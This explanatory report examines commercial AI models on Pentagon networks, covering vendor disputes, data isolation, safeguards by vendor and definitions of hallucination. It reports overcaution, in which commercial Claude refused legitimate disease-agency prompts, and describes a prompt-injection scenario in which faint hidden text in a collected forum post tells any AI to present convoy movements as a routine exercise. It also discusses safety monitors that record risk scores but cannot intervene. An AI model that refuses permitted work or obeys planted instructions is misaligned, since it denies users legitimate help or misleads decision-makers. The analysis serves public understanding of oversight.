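Officials can also disagree about whether a system is secure enough. The Air Force's chatbot NIPRGPT had about 700,000 users across the Pentagon, yet the Army blocked it in April 2025 over "cybersecurity and data governance", according to SOAA's *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports that Hegseth's strategy memo called for rapid "reciprocity", in which one part of the department accepts another's authorisation instead of repeating the work. This would save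 months but make a second review like the Army's less likely.

The 100,000 agents that staff built on GenAI.mil are also authorised for IL5 data. Nobody could have examined each one within a few months, so the approval must in practice apply to the platform and cover whatever instructions a user writes on it.

### Replacing the model

Once deployed, the model does not change, which became important in the Anthropic case. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, had argued in a memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during military operations. Anthropic replied with evidence that a deployed model cannot change by itself, and that the company cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model, which then replaces the old one entirely. The government did not rebut this evidence, and conceded that Claude was no riskier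 than any other "black box" model.

Static weights help analysts because a model that a team tests in March still has the same weights in June, whereas a company can change a public chatbot at any time. The test results can still go out of date if somebody changes the standing instructions or the connected documents. The weights also become outdated, so the agency eventually has to repeat most of the steps with a newer model.

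Turning a public model into an internal tool used to be very slow. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) gives 18 months as the time GPT-4 took to reach Microsoft's top secret cloud, though only about 14 months passed between the model's public release in March 2023 and Microsoft's announcement in May 2024. Hegseth's memo now makes it a condition of buying AI that the newest models can reach the department within 30 days of public release. The memo calls this rule "AI model parity", and Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes it under that name.

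Gemini 3.1 Pro missed that target but came much closer than GPT-4 had. GenAI.mil users got it in April 2026, eight weeks after commercial customers, though some had already used a preview for several weeks. ChatGPT Mil was slower. Work began in February, an OpenAI official expected it in early July, and it went live on 31 August with a model that was no longer OpenAI's newest. Some of that delay came from bringing in a new supplier, so later updates should be quicker.

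Switching suppliers is harder than it looks. A source close to Palantir calls it "simple to swap out the models" (Scientific American, *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*). But in mid-March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products then used in operations in Iran (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). By 10 September about 90 percent of the classified work had moved, Michael told reporters (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

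Installing the new weights was probably the easy part of those six months. Teams had written instructions and software around how Claude responded, and a replacement can respond differently to the same prompt. Michael, who had been the Pentagon's main negotiator in the dispute with Anthropic, said that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok faster than both, but he gave no measurements.

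### What the separation protects

Internal versions do protect data better. OpenAI says that data on GenAI.mil stays isolated in the government environment and does not train or improve its "public or commercial models". These limits address the two kinds of leak DeLaCerda described: outsiders getting at stored prompts, and one person's text resurfacing in a later model. If Madhu Gottumukkala, the acting cyber chief, had put his contracting documents into a tool like this, they would probably have stayed in a system approved for them. OpenAI's wording still allows the data to be used to train a model that only the government uses.

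But the consumer version is a weak comparison for ChatGPT Mil, because big AI companies also sell business contracts to banks and law firms, which have secrets too. These contracts commonly promise not to train on customers' data, and some also limit how long the company keeps prompts or let the customer control accounts and logs. On training alone, ChatGPT Mil may offer little that a bank couldn't buy. Fortune (2026) warns that sensitive documents given to a commercial model could still end up in future training or in a temporary cache, and describes small companies that build protective software around the models. The training risk is mainly for customers whose contracts don't rule it out, but a cache can be a problem even when the contract rules out training.

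The larger difference is how much the customer has to trust the company. Under an ordinary business contract, prompts usually pass through computers that the maker or its cloud partner controls, and the customer relies on a promise about what happens there. In the Claude deployment that the court examined, Anthropic had no means of seeing the department's prompts, so the department didn't need such a promise from Anthropic. A bank could get close to this by running open weights on its own machines, as the British trade department does within Amazon's cloud, but few businesses can have the NSA test the result for weaknesses.

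ChatGPT Mil seems to fall somewhere between the two. It runs in a government cloud, which is more than a promise, but OpenAI did not say in its announcement whether any of its employees can see prompts. On classified networks, OpenAI says its own engineers, with security clearances, will help the government, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop". Clearances are a serious control, and these people may catch problems that officials would miss, but keeping prompts inside a government network does not necessarily keep them from everyone at the company. Other firms may also be involved. Anthropic often supplied Claude through a contractor or partner platform, which then became part of the data path.

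### What it leaves exposed

Isolating a network does not restrict people who already have access to it. Many large organisations have folders that too many staff can open, and the documents in them stay private mainly because nobody knows to look. A model with retrieval removes that protection. If the search program runs with its own broad permissions instead of the user's, an ordinary question about railways could bring back a report from a human source whom the analyst has no right to know about. The program has to check the user's rights at every search, and those rights have to be set correctly. This becomes more work as the Pentagon connects more databases. Sharing an agent raises the same problem, because colleagues may be able to query the documents that its creator uploaded. Schaeffer complains that GenAI.mil makes users add colleagues to an agent one at a time instead of sending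 a link, but this inconvenience also keeps the documents from spreading.

Prompt injection is a different danger, in which someone hides instructions for a model in a document it will process. It can come from outside even when the network is disconnected. Standing instructions, the user's question and retrieved passages all reach the model as text, and no known method reliably makes it follow the first two while treating the passages only as information. Suppose someone in unit X's army adds a line to the local forum post about closed roads, in lettering too faint for a person to notice, that tells any AI system to describe the convoys as a routine autumn exercise. Collectors copy the post into the agency's database as part of their job, and the hidden line passes every barrier as ordinary data.

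A disconnected network would make it hard for the model to send secrets back to whoever planted the line, but it wouldn't stop the summary from misleading the general. A model that can act as well as write could do more damage, since an agent with access to email could forward a document to the wrong person. Schaeffer's agent could not email his morning brief even to himself, which frustrated him but also kept it from leaking documents by email.

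Static weights don't prevent this attack, because it doesn't change the weights. Michael's memo described AI models as "acutely vulnerable to manipulation", which is reasonable as a general statement. However, he was worried about manipulation by the manufacturer, and the evidence in court showed that Anthropic had no access to the deployed model. Manipulation through the documents that an intelligence agency collects from its adversaries is much more plausible.

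Logs need protection too. A log of the work on unit X should carry the same marking as the most secret item in it, with the same limits on who may read it, even among the technicians who maintain the system. A list of risk scores could be even more revealing, since it would point a spy or a curious colleague to the most sensitive prompts. The agency could reduce this danger by deleting logs sooner, but if the judgment about unit X turned out to be wrong eight months later, investigators might have no logs to examine.

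### What staff still can't do

For many users, the most obvious difference is that the internal version does less than the public one. One official told Vincent in September 2026 that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official said that GenAI.mil had no API (the connection that lets other software call a model) and that users could not build agents or use the tool inside an inbox.

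Some of that conflicts with other accounts. Staff had built more than 100,000 agents by April, and Schaeffer's review mentions an API, though its connection often failed. The official may have meant agents that can act across several programs, which Schaeffer couldn't build either. The twelve-to-one ratio is one person's estimate and probably reflects the tasks that person does most. But Schaeffer, who is broadly positive about the site, reports many smaller gaps. The site couldn't produce a spreadsheet file, often failed when generating documents or images, and responded more slowly than commercial tools. It also kept no memory between conversations, which he thought might be a deliberate security measure.

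He reviewed the site when it offered Gemini, before ChatGPT Mil arrived. ChatGPT Mil can keep the files and conversations from a months-long project together, which may fill part of the memory gap. It launched with chat, files, projects and custom versions that users can set up for repeated tasks, and the department promised other features "sequenced over time". Some staff had already lost features they liked in the move to GenAI.mil. SOAA cites a defence official who considered the retired NIPRGPT more capable than the early site.

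These gaps matter for secrecy as well as convenience. When a tool takes four hours to do a 20-minute job, users have a strong reason to paste a draft into a personal account, where none of the Pentagon's protections apply and no government log will record it. The official with the Claude subscription did not admit to taking government documents home, and may never have done so.

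## Does the internal version block misuse better than the public one?

Anthropic's public service has a separate program that can stop harmful requests, but the version of Claude it built for national security agencies does not. Outsiders know this because Anthropic sued the government, and on 27 August 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out how the two versions differ, in facts that neither side disputed. Public information about ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok on classified networks comes mostly from company announcements, press reports and heavily redacted contracts.

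An individual can misuse a model by breaking the agency's rules, as when an analyst looks up a former partner's phone records. The agency itself can also misuse a model, by using it for something that the law or the maker's contract forbids. A control that catches the first kind of misuse may do nothing to stop the second, because the agency runs the control.

### How Claude Gov differs from Claude

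Public Claude has three layers of protection. Anthropic trains the model to behave well, so it declines some requests by itself. Separate programs called safety classifiers score requests or answers for harmful use in real time and can sometimes intervene. Customers also accept the company's usage policy.

Suppose someone uses clever wording to get around the public model's training, and the model explains how to make a nerve agent. A separate classifier may still block the answer. If the same wording worked on Claude Gov, the answer would reach the user. The monitoring program would record a high risk score, but it can't intervene, and Anthropic can't read the scores. Someone in the government would have to notice the score and act on it, and the District Court did not establish whether anyone there reads the scores.

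At this layer, the internal version blocks less than the public one. That may be a reasonable way to police individual staff, because the agency has vetted them, knows their names and can dismiss or prosecute them. Cleared analysts are also much less likely than anonymous strangers to want a nerve agent. If someone reads the record, the threat of being caught may deter some of the misuse that a filter would block. But this approach offers little protection when a senior official orders the forbidden use, because the people who could read the scores work for that official.

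The usage policy for defence work is looser too. By January 2026 it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a person deciding. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce either ban and could not directly see how the department used Claude.

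Anthropic used the same defence when the Pentagon suggested that it might disable Claude during an operation. In an appeals court filing described in Axios' *Anthropic*, the company denied having any "kill switch". That is a good answer to an accusation of sabotage, but it also implies that the company can't interfere with a forbidden operation.

The war in Iran showed that Anthropic could see little of how the military used its models. Biddle cites a Wall Street Journal report from March that US Central Command had used them in its bombing campaign, including to identify targets. When Bloomberg News later asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. Identifying targets for people to approve would not by itself have broken the ban on autonomous warfare,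 but if someone had broken it, Anthropic would probably have learned of it from news reports.

### When a refusal is worth having

Anthropic also changed the model's behaviour. When it announced Claude Gov, Anthropic wrote that the models "refuse less when engaging with classified information" and that they went through the same safety testing as its other models.

Removing the public model's caution about classified documents may matter less than it sounds. That caution makes sense for a public model because a member of the public who has a document marked secret probably shouldn't. On a secret network such markings are everywhere, and a model that refused to work with them would be useless. Training it to accept them need not make it more likely to help with anything harmful.

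A model can also refuse needlessly because of a request's subject. An intercepted call about unit X, the imaginary brigade near the border, might include two officers discussing which bridge to destroy. An analyst who asks for a translation is not helping them destroy the bridge, and if the model refuses, the general may learn of the plan too late.

In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The District Court did not describe the prompts, but a disease agency has everyday reasons to ask how a dangerous germ spreads. Anthropic worked with the government and partner companies to fix the problem, which was still only "almost resolved" according to an email sent to the Pentagon in December or later. The government's lawyers later cited the episode repeatedly against Anthropic,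 but the judge found no sign that the health agency thought the limits were malicious or careless, or that it was unhappy with the outcome.

Refusals are more useful when almost no legitimate user needs the answer, as with the nerve agent. They can also make a user pause. For example, an analyst who asks which Americans in a data set are most likely to join a protest may consult a supervisor or a lawyer if the model refuses.

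A model is poorly suited to enforcing surveillance law as a whole, though. Finding everyone who called a certain number may be lawful if the phone belongs to a foreign officer abroad and unlawful if it belongs to an American. The model may not be able to tell from the prompt whose phone it is or what legal authority the analyst has, and refusing all such requests would block a lot of lawful work. Restricting access to the phone records and auditing searches is a better way to enforce such rules.

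Neither Anthropic's announcement nor the court's findings include refusal rates, so outsiders can't tell whether the company removed only the needless refusals.

There is clearer evidence of what the Pentagon wanted. The disputed contract document that The Intercept obtained defines OpenAI's "Mission Models" as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed contract, then told the reporters hours later to disregard the confirmation. OpenAI says that the department proposed the phrase, that OpenAI rejected it and that the final agreement omits it. The Pentagon says none of its active contracts with the company contain the phrase.

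Those denials are specific and may well be true, but neither party had released the final text when the article appeared. Even a rejected draft is good evidence of what the department asked for. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer and now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, thinks the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards". It could also have meant fewer mistakes like the ones at the health agency, but the definition makes no exception for requests a model should refuse.

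### The dispute over "any lawful use"

During talks in autumn 2025 about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 then required "any lawful use" wording in all the department's contracts for AI services. The wording matters most on classified networks. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) described it as "hardly relevant" to unclassified work.

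Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans, partly for technical reasons. The company thought Claude too unreliable for weapons that act without human involvement, given the harm a mistake could do. It also thought AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that a user could end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended".

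Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave it three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what the country needs. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats Claude as too dangerous to use and the second treats it as essential. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for some. The formal supply chain risk designation followed on 3 March. The next morning the Pentagon's chief negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the latest draft contract.

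Judge Rita Lin cited that email in August when she ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. She also found that the government had denied the company a fair process and that the designation broke the law Hegseth had relied on. But she wrote that the department could still choose another supplier.

A month later, however, the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington, ruled against Anthropic. Hegseth had also excluded the company under a second law, a 2018 procurement security act, and challenges to that decision go straight to the appeals court. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported the ruling on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the two-to-one majority as finding "ample support" for the department's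 view that keeping Claude in its systems was a national security risk.

In October, Anthropic asked all the judges of that court to rehear the case, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026). Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Anthropic therefore has one judgment that the government retaliated against it unlawfully and another that keeps it out of the department's supply chain.

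Both cases matter for safeguards because they affect what limits the next supplier will dare to ask for, though neither was about whether anyone had misused Claude. A maker that insists on limits now risks exclusion, and the trade associations that supported Anthropic in the California case said their members feared similar treatment. But the department spent months trying to remove two bans that Anthropic had no technical power to enforce. That suggests its officials expected to be bound by them, so a limit can have some force even without technical enforcement.

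### The department's case

Hegseth's side denies that it wants to break the law. It argues that elected leaders and the commanders under them answer for military decisions, and that a supplier should not add its own rules. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes this argument for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. He writes that the August decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier the military depends on "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

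In a court declaration, for example, Michael wrote that Anthropic's leaders had told the department at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the bans. Judge Lin pointed out that he was describing an offer to allow exceptions, and she found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any other role in operational decisions. Amodei had also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Still, Michael's objection is fair, because a commander shouldn't have to wait on the phone for a company executive during an attack.

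Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas raised another worry about Claude at the hearing in May: "It might not work in ways the government wants it to work." A tool that might refuse halfway through a task is a problem for soldiers. But every language model is somewhat unpredictable, including the ones that replaced Claude, so this is a better argument for testing models, or for having several, than for removing contract terms. Michael himself told Vincent that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, whichever company made it.

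The department could add that companies don't reliably maintain their own restrictions. Biddle notes that OpenAI's terms explicitly banned "military and warfare" uses until about two years ago, and that Google dropped a similar ban the year after. Voters had no say in either change. This supports setting the limits in public law, but it doesn't show that the law is adequate, and "any lawful use" leaves nearly all of the limits to the law.

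### OpenAI's alternative

On 27 February, the day Trump banned Anthropic, OpenAI signed an agreement covering classified networks. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes a clause that allows "all lawful purposes" and lists the company's own protections: the models run only in the cloud, OpenAI runs and updates its own classifiers, and its security-cleared engineers and safety researchers stay involved. OpenAI claims the agreement has "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments, including Anthropic's".

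The claim is plausible for live monitoring. Claude Gov's monitor could not act and Anthropic could not read it, whereas OpenAI says its classifiers let it verify independently that nobody crosses its red lines. OpenAI does not say in its announcement whether the classifiers block a forbidden request or only report it. Fortune (2026) reported on 2 March that OpenAI still planned to build the technical systems that would enforce its limits. The government released the contract with its "System Oversight" section completely blacked out.

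Keeping the model in the cloud makes it hard to run on board a drone, and OpenAI relies heavily on this when it says its models can't power autonomous weapons. Cloud deployment changes little for intelligence analysis, because analysts work through cloud networks anyway. A model in the cloud could help choose a target that a person then approves, and the published terms don't clearly forbid this.

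In a memo to his staff about the deal, also dated 27 February, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" and described much of what OpenAI and the department were saying about it as "just straight up lies". He was writing about a competitor that was taking over his customer, so his tone should be discounted somewhat. But there is good reason to doubt a classifier here, because it works only from the text. A table of phone locations looks much the same whether it came from a foreign network, a court-approved request or a commercial data broker, and a ranked list of targets looks the same whether or not a person will review it.

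OpenAI published its defence before the memo became public, so it was answering Anthropic's earlier public statement. It argued that the classifiers, cloud hosting, contract and cleared staff would reinforce one another, and that other labs had weakened their guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies. That description of other labs is close to what Judge Lin later found about Claude Gov. Cleared staff could supply some of the context the classifier lacks, since a person can ask where a table came from. Biddle reports that OpenAI's contract allows engineers to work inside combatant commands, the military's regional and specialised headquarters. But their job is to help officials set up and use the system, which could make them less inclined to object to how officials use it.

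The contract's wording on surveillance improved after criticism. The original text barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, conceded that it "left legitimate questions unanswered" about new kinds of legal surveillance, TechRadar reported. On 2 March OpenAI announced an added clause that forbids deliberately tracking Americans, including with personal data the government has bought. Buying and analysing such data is otherwise largely legal, so the clause is stricter than the law.

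The new clause covers only deliberate surveillance, though. It doesn't clearly deal with a case Anthropic had worried about, in which a user collects more than she intended, for instance by asking a broad question about border traffic and getting back the movements of thousands of Americans.

The limits could also weaken if the government changes its rules. OpenAI says its contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later changes would not loosen it. *All Lawful Use*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, replies that contract law does not usually work that way. The published text supports OpenAI in one place, where it cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons by date (25 January 2023). But the surveillance clauses refer to "applicable" law and directives, which a government lawyer could argue includes later versions. OpenAI says it could end the contract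 if the department broke the terms.

The most important limit on intelligence work may be the exclusion of whole agencies. According to OpenAI, the department affirmed that defence intelligence agencies "like the NSA" would not use the service without a new agreement. Taken literally, this would also exclude the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, and with them a large share of American analysts. It might not cover intelligence officers on a commander's staff, and it would not cover the CIA, which is outside the department. The exclusion may not have lasted. OpenAI was one of the eight companies with agreements announced on 1 May, and in a July letter to Hegseth, Warren (2026) had to ask whether the company's terms were still the same as in February.

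### Google and xAI

Google seems to have accepted looser terms. In *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, Axios confirmed with a source that the company had agreed to "all lawful use" of Gemini, including in classified settings. The article also cites The Information's report that Google will adjust its safety settings at the government's request. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, complained that Google "can't veto usage" and was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". Google responded that it still opposed using AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

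Adjusting a filter on request can be reasonable. Anthropic did something similar for the health agency, which let disease experts do their jobs. But the maker needs to be able to refuse. If Turner is right, Google can't, so the government sets the filter on the classified version and Google maintains it.

The terms for xAI's Grok are the least known. Warren cites a news report from 23 February that xAI had reached a deal for classified systems. A few days before that report, a senior official told Axios that the administration was confident "the other two labs", apparently OpenAI and Google, would accept "all lawful use". This suggests that xAI had already accepted it. SpaceX, which owns xAI, joined the agreements of 1 May, which DefenseScoop (2026) describes as covering "lawful operational use".

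Biddle found no section on oversight in the xAI or Google papers that the government released. But those papers came from the 2025 prototype contracts. OpenAI's oversight section appears in its contract for classified networks, and the government had not yet handed over xAI's or Google's contracts for those networks. Grok may therefore have undisclosed filters and monitoring there. xAI did not answer Biddle's questions.

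### Who checks the government?

Once a contract permits any lawful use, the remaining limits on the agency are the law, its own rules and the people who enforce them.

Surveillance law restricts agencies most when they intercept Americans' communications, and much less when they buy data. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group that supported Anthropic in court, told Fortune that the government may lawfully buy data from brokers, and that using AI to analyse enough of it could amount to mass surveillance. An analyst would once have needed months to piece together one person's life from such records, which gave people some protection. A language model could do the same for thousands of people. Rules on searches also need someone to audit compliance, as the FBI's improper searches under Section 702 showed, and risk scores likewise need someone to read them.

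The law sets even fewer limits on weapons. Warren writes that no statute forbids the department from using lethal autonomous weapons. The department's own directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a defence secretary can rewrite it.

Executive policy has moved towards fewer restrictions. Hegseth's January strategy, the source of the "any lawful use" rule, has a section on responsible AI headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

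By contrast, the framework issued with President Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI prohibited certain uses outright, including tracking people solely for exercising their constitutional rights. It also required agencies to warn readers when intelligence analysis was based only on AI output. The CIA's first AI-generated report would have needed such a warning if it really had no human involvement. In January 2025, however, President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI and told officials to review the policies that had followed from it. It is unclear whether the memorandum survived, so it is not a reliable safeguard today.

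Inspectors general and the Pentagon's test office could examine what outsiders can't, such as the logs of risk scores or the settings of Google's filters. Inspectors general investigate waste and abuse inside their own departments. The test office (the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation) reports on whether military equipment works in realistic conditions. Hegseth ordered its staff cut by about half in 2025. It is unclear whether any of them has examined the commercial models on classified networks, and any findings might be secret.

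After the Pentagon's chief AI office awarded the July 2025 contracts, DefenseScoop asked whether and how it had vetted the four companies' models beforehand. The office did not give a full answer.

Congress can demand the contracts, but apparently still did not have them in July 2026. Warren wrote that, despite earlier requests, the department had revealed only that the eight agreements allow lawful operational use. She asked for the full text, any differences between the companies' terms, and an explanation of how the department tests the models against one another. She also asked why it had chosen Reflection, which had not yet released a model.

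Ordinary spending records are little help to legislators or anyone else. Poulson, who writes a newsletter on military technology, explains that for AI the Pentagon favours a type of agreement that doesn't have to be disclosed in the federal spending database.

When Google signed its deal, Axios reported that Congress was far from passing limits on military AI, though campaigners hoped to add some to the annual defence bill. One group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, wanted a "five-second rule" for AI weapons to give the person in charge time to think before approving a strike.

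The most detailed public findings on these tools come from Judge Lin's order, which established that Claude Gov's monitor could not intervene, that Anthropic could not read the monitor's scores, and that the usage policy was only a contractual limit. Lin was deciding whether the government had punished a company unlawfully, so she had no reason to look for analysts who had misused Claude, and she did not examine the models that have replaced it. Most of what is known about OpenAI's terms comes from the company's announcement, with some details from contract papers that journalists sued to obtain.

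### The safeguards by vendor

The table covers the public version of Claude and the versions for national security customers. The OpenAI, Google and xAI rows describe terms for classified networks, and the terms for those companies' models on GenAI.mil may differ.

| Version | Training and refusals | Live filters | Limits in the contract | What the maker can see or stop | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
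| Public Claude | Trained to decline harmful requests | Can intervene | Full usage policy | Can detect harmful use and sometimes stop it | District Court |
| Claude Gov | Refuses less on classified material | Records risk scores but can't intervene | Looser policy, with bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare | Can't see prompts or scores, and can't shut the model down | District Court, Anthropic |
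| OpenAI | Keeps its safety training, according to the company; refusal rates not public | Company runs its own classifiers; whether they block requests is not public | Lawful purposes, with limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons; defence intelligence agencies excluded as of March 2026 | Says it can verify its red lines and end the contract | OpenAI |
| Google | Not public | Adjusted at the government's request, according to press reports | "All lawful use" | No veto, according to a Google DeepMind researcher | Axios |
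| xAI | Not public | Not public | "Lawful operational use" | Not public | DefenseScoop |

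## How does a hallucination differ from an ordinary error?

No filter or contract term in that table checks whether an answer is true, so a cleared analyst can ask a lawful question on an accredited network and still get a false statement. How hard that statement is to find and correct depends partly on how it arose.

An error is a false claim, whatever its cause. A hallucination is content that a model presents as fact without support in its sources or knowledge. Whether a claim is true doesn't depend on whether the model had support for it, so a sentence can be an error, a hallucination, both or neither.

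### Support and truth

Suppose the analyst who follows unit X, the imaginary brigade near the border, asks an internal tool to summarise the week's reporting. The summary might contain any of these four sentences.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | "The brigade has cancelled leave." A human source reported it, and the source was right. | "The brigade has closed its depot." The summary matches a real report, but the report is wrong. This is an error and not a hallucination. |
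| Unsupported | "The brigade has loaded its bridging equipment." No report mentions this, but it happens to be so. This is a hallucination and not an error. | "An intercept from Tuesday contains the order to move." There was no such intercept and no such order. This is both. |

Intelligence services have always had to cope with faithful summaries of false reports, and they usually do so by attributing claims to their sources. "A source reports that the brigade has closed its depot" is true even if the source is wrong, and the general can see who made the claim.

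The lucky guess about bridging equipment is easier to overlook, because nothing goes wrong. The general gets a correct fact but has no more reason to believe it than if it were false. If the analyst later learns that it was right, she may put more trust in the next claim the model makes up.

A claim can also go beyond the reports without being a hallucination. The judgment that unit X is "probably preparing to move" may appear in no report, but it is supported if the flatcars, the fuel and the cancelled leave make it likely. An imaginary attack plan that the analyst requests to test her own thinking isn't a hallucination either, because nobody is presenting it as fact.

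### Faithful to a document or true about the world

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal et al., 2025) gives an example of a possible hallucination that is not a factual error. A model receives the passage "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and a question about where Holmes lives. It answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries might call this answer a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who studies general question answering might not, because it is true.

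"Hallucination" first described machine translations that had nothing to do with the original text. Researchers working on summaries then applied the word to anything in a summary that the source document did not support, even if it was accurate. In *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman (2025) give the example of a model that correctly names Jane Austen as the author of *Pride and Prejudice* but adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797, which the reference text doesn't mention. They call this addition extrinsic. Naming Charles Dickens as the author would be intrinsic, because it contradicts the text. As chatbots spread, many researchers began using "hallucination" for fluent falsehoods about the world in general.

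Liu and colleagues want anyone who measures hallucination to state what counts as the truth, how much of it the model can see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. In intelligence work, the answers depend on the task. Suppose a foreign army's spokesman announces that unit X is on a routine exercise, and all the other reporting suggests that he is lying. A summary of his announcement should repeat the claim and attribute it to him. A model that silently corrected it would remove a clue that the army may have something to hide. In an assessment of what unit X is doing, however, repeating the claim as fact would be a serious error.

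Even the best-known theorists of hallucination have used more than one definition. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) treats a hallucination as a plausible falsehood, and so as one kind of error. A guess that happened to be true would not count. An earlier mathematical framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, who also co-wrote the 2025 paper, has no separate notion of truth. According to *Innovation* (2026), a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates in that framework if and only if it produces statements absent from Wikipedia. When a supplier promises an agency 40 percent fewer hallucinations, the agency should ask which definition the supplier is using.

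### Confabulation and other names

NIST, the US standards institute, prefers the word "confabulation". Its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) defines this as "confidently stated but erroneous or false content", and includes output that contradicts the prompt or the model's own earlier statements. It notes that some commenters object to "hallucination" and "fabrication" because the words attribute human characteristics to a machine. In medicine, a patient who hallucinates has a sensory experience with no external cause, as Cossio (2025) points out in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*. That meaning is also a poor fit, because a language model that invents a report isn't seeing anything.

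"Confabulation" is a closer match, since doctors use it for false stories that fill gaps in memory without any intent to deceive. But it still describes something patients do, so the objection partly applies. "Fabrication" has a drawback in this field, because intelligence officers already call a human source who makes up reports a fabricator.

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of hallucination that may need different remedies. They count only confident falsehoods as hallucinations, then rephrase the question in several ways. If no version produces the right answer, the model probably lacks the knowledge or can't retrieve it, and they call the fault a confabulation. If some version does, they call it a semantic illusion. The name comes from a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. People answer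 "two" although they know it was Noah.

Rephrasing a question about an intercept might therefore correct a misreading, but it can't supply a report that the model never received. Kim and colleagues tested 14 existing methods on two models and found that remedies worked far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations. Detection methods flagged confident falsehoods less often than answers in which the model had already expressed uncertainty. An analyst needs the opposite, because expressed uncertainty already gives her a reason to check. She also can't easily run their test herself, because it requires the correct answers, which she is asking the model to provide.

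Many researchers don't make these distinctions. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that 35 percent defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from admitted uncertainty, but only four said they had done so in their own work.

### Why models invent facts

Kalai and colleagues, a team of four, three of whom worked at OpenAI, trace hallucination to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to reproduce the statistical patterns of a huge collection of text. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but they can't work out a stranger's birthday that way. When the team asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model in May 2025, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

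Their proof begins with an easier task than writing, which is sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Any language model can do this if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. The team tests this sorter on a mixture that is half valid statements and half errors, and proves that:

rate of false output ≥ 2 × rate of sorting mistakes − (number of valid statements ÷ number of false ones) − miscalibration

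Miscalibration here is the gap between the probability the model gives to the statements it rates as likely and how often those statements occur in the training text. Ordinary training keeps this gap small. The middle term is also small when there are many ways to be wrong. A birthday, for example, has 364 wrong dates for each right one. When both terms are small, a model that missorts 10 percent of statements should produce falsehoods at least about 20 percent of the time.

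For facts without a pattern, the bound depends on how rare they are. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The bound builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much of a population an observer hasn't yet seen. If many of the birthdays in a sample appear only once, there are probably many others that don't appear at all.

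Much of what an analyst wants to know about unit X, such as the name of the brigade's fuel depot, may appear in one public document or none. Retrieval helps only if the search finds a report that names the depot.

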